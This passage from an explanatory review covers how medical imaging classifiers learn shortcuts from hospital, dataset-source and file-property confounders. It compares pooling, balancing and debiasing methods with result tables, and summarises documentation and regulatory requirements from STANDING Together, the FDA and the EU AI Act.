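Neither method works on traces that nobody can see. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) prepared mammograms from three collections in the same way, removing labels, markers and background, cropping each image to the breast and rescaling its brightness. A linear classifier on top of a frozen medical encoder could still identify the source collection with an average AUROC of 0.9998.

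Image file properties can reveal the label. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested this on a collection of children's chest radiographs with a classifier that used no pixels, only properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) for pneumonia was 99.2% in cross-validation on the training images and 49.6%, or chance, on the official test images. If developers merge the official sets and split them again at random, the training and test images can have the same file differences, so the test no longer exposes the shortcut.

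### Pooling hospitals

Adding images from another hospital to make a training set more varied can introduce a new confounder. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained DenseNet-121 networks on four public chest X-ray collections to predict nine labels, such as pneumonia and enlarged heart. They then added a second collection to the training set and tested the networks on images from both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, with the groups defined by hospital and diagnosis.

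Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. With the training set kept the same size, the figure rose to 51%. The added images nearly always helped with detecting enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder to detect.

The harm was usually greater when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease. A hospital shortcut would explain this, but so would a simpler mechanism. Adding mostly healthy patients lowers the predicted probability of disease for everyone, so more true cases fall below a fixed threshold. The shortcut still seems to have played a large part, because in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the images that a rule based only on the hospital would get right and fell on the others.

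As in the earlier study of pooled radiographs, the hospital was easy to detect. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from the central 8 × 8 pixels.

#### Does balancing make pooling safe?

Compton and colleagues discarded images without the disease from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. Pneumonia rates were 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 1.3% in the NIH collection, so matching them this way means discarding roughly 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images.

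Balancing improved on simple pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. It also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because of the lost data. A developer should therefore train on data from one hospital, from both, and from both after balancing, then compare the three models on a test set with separate results for each hospital.

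#### Adding only positives

Pooling datasets is riskier when the new source supplies only one class. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues started with a Canadian breast-screening collection, in which few exams were suspicious, and added abnormal cases from two other collections. AUROC on the Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one added source, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both.

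They attribute the loss to differences between the sources, which the classifier could use instead of signs of disease. This is hard to reconcile with their AUROC of only 0.648 to 0.653 when the test included external positives. A classifier that relied on the source should score nearly all of those positives above the Canadian negatives, which would raise AUROC sharply. Another possible explanation is the training method. Every batch had exactly 20 positives, so external cases replaced Canadian ones, and the classifier saw fewer examples of the subtle findings in the test set.

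In the most extreme design, each source supplies only some of the labels. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) studied this with pooled micro-CT scans and classifiers that identified mutations. Holding out a source, the usual test for such a shortcut, can remove a label entirely in this design. A simpler classifier based on anatomical landmarks had a similar problem, which suggests that the dataset's design was the cause, not the type of model. Reweighting cannot help here because some combinations of source and label have no images.

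### When the data cannot be rebalanced

When a group is empty or too small, or nobody has recorded the confounder, developers can change how the network trains or correct it afterwards. They can recalibrate the scores separately for images with and without the confounder, but this requires a confounder label for each new patient. Two comparisons from 2026 tested other methods under strong confounding, one with thousands of images and the other with 800.

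#### Separating disease from confounder

Müller and Berens tested ways to separate a network's features for the disease from its features for the confounder. The networks they had trained on 95% aligned images did badly when the test set reversed the link. They compared these networks with several alternatives:

- Rebalancing repeats the rare images until all groups are equally common.
- Adversarial training adds a classifier that tries to predict the confounder from the network's features, and trains the network to make it fail.
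- Distance correlation is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two sets of features are independent. Training penalises it.
- Mutual information estimation has the same aim but uses an extra network to measure the dependence.

| Method | Fluid around the lung, confounded by sex | Deposits under the retina, confounded by noise filter | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
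| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 / 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 / 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 / 76 |

The middle columns show AUROC on the reversed test sets. On the chest radiographs, rebalancing accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the extra point from adding distance correlation is well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, the combination seems to have helped more, though results with rebalancing alone varied by about nine points.

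The confounder remained in the networks' features after rebalancing. On the retinal scans, a simple classifier could detect the noise filter from the disease features with 80% accuracy, compared with 84% after ordinary training. AUROC still improved because the network relied less on the filter. Adding distance correlation reduced the simple classifier's accuracy to 55%, close to guessing.

These methods still need a confounder label for every training image. The networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for the disease and two for the confounder, so the results may not hold for ordinary classifiers with hundreds of features.

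#### Very few misaligned images

Delzer and Bender chose a harder setting, with 800 training images for most tasks and only eight in each rare group. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch and then tried to correct them. Two of the methods, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set and Group DRO, do not use explanations of the network's decisions. The other three do:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the confounder and removes it.
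- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the confounder has changed, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups:

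| Task (confounder) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (watermark opacity) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital), two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital), one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
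| Ovarian follicle stage (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

In the first three rows, 98% of the training images were aligned. CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison. It in effect rebalances the data by creating misaligned images, so it can work even when a group has no training images. It can also fail for no obvious reason. On the tumour images with one rare group, average accuracy did not improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%.

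The comparison favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Last-layer retraining had no new images to learn from and usually had to reuse 32 training images that the network already classified almost perfectly, which left little error to correct.

On the follicle task, which had a natural confounder and at least 93 training images in every group, last-layer retraining came within 1.2 points of CFKD. The test set had about 150 images, so that difference could easily be chance. A simple correction may therefore be enough once the rare groups contain around 100 images.

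All the methods except CFKD need confounder labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get them by grouping similar saliency maps, but this worked reliably only for a very simple confounder. Only 20% of the pictures it labelled as unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark had the watermark. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the smiling task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. The validation sets were also weak, with only two images per rare group.

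With so little data, collecting or labelling even a few dozen more misaligned images may be a better use of effort than a more elaborate correction method. Those images would also make it possible to check whether the correction had worked.

### What documentation and regulation ask for

Most of these remedies depend on someone having recorded the confounder. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in December 2024, people who assemble health datasets should describe whom the data represent, how they collected the data and any biases they know of. Developers should also check how well a system works for patient groups that may be at a disadvantage. The recommendations mainly address fairness between groups of people, so a dataset's documentation could cover age, sex and ethnicity thoroughly and still omit a confounder such as chest drains.

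The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, and report performance in relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates what reviewers expect.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes many medical devices as high-risk systems. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to document the origin and preparation of their data, examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The 2024 text also allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical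 devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

Article 10 also requires data to be sufficiently representative, but a classifier can still learn a shortcut from representative data. If 80% of a hospital's pneumothorax images show a drain, so will about 80% of those in a representative sample, and balancing the sample to remove the link between drains and pneumothorax makes it less representative. A manufacturer can deal with this by keeping both a representative test set and a balanced one, and by publishing the number of images with and without each known confounder in every class.
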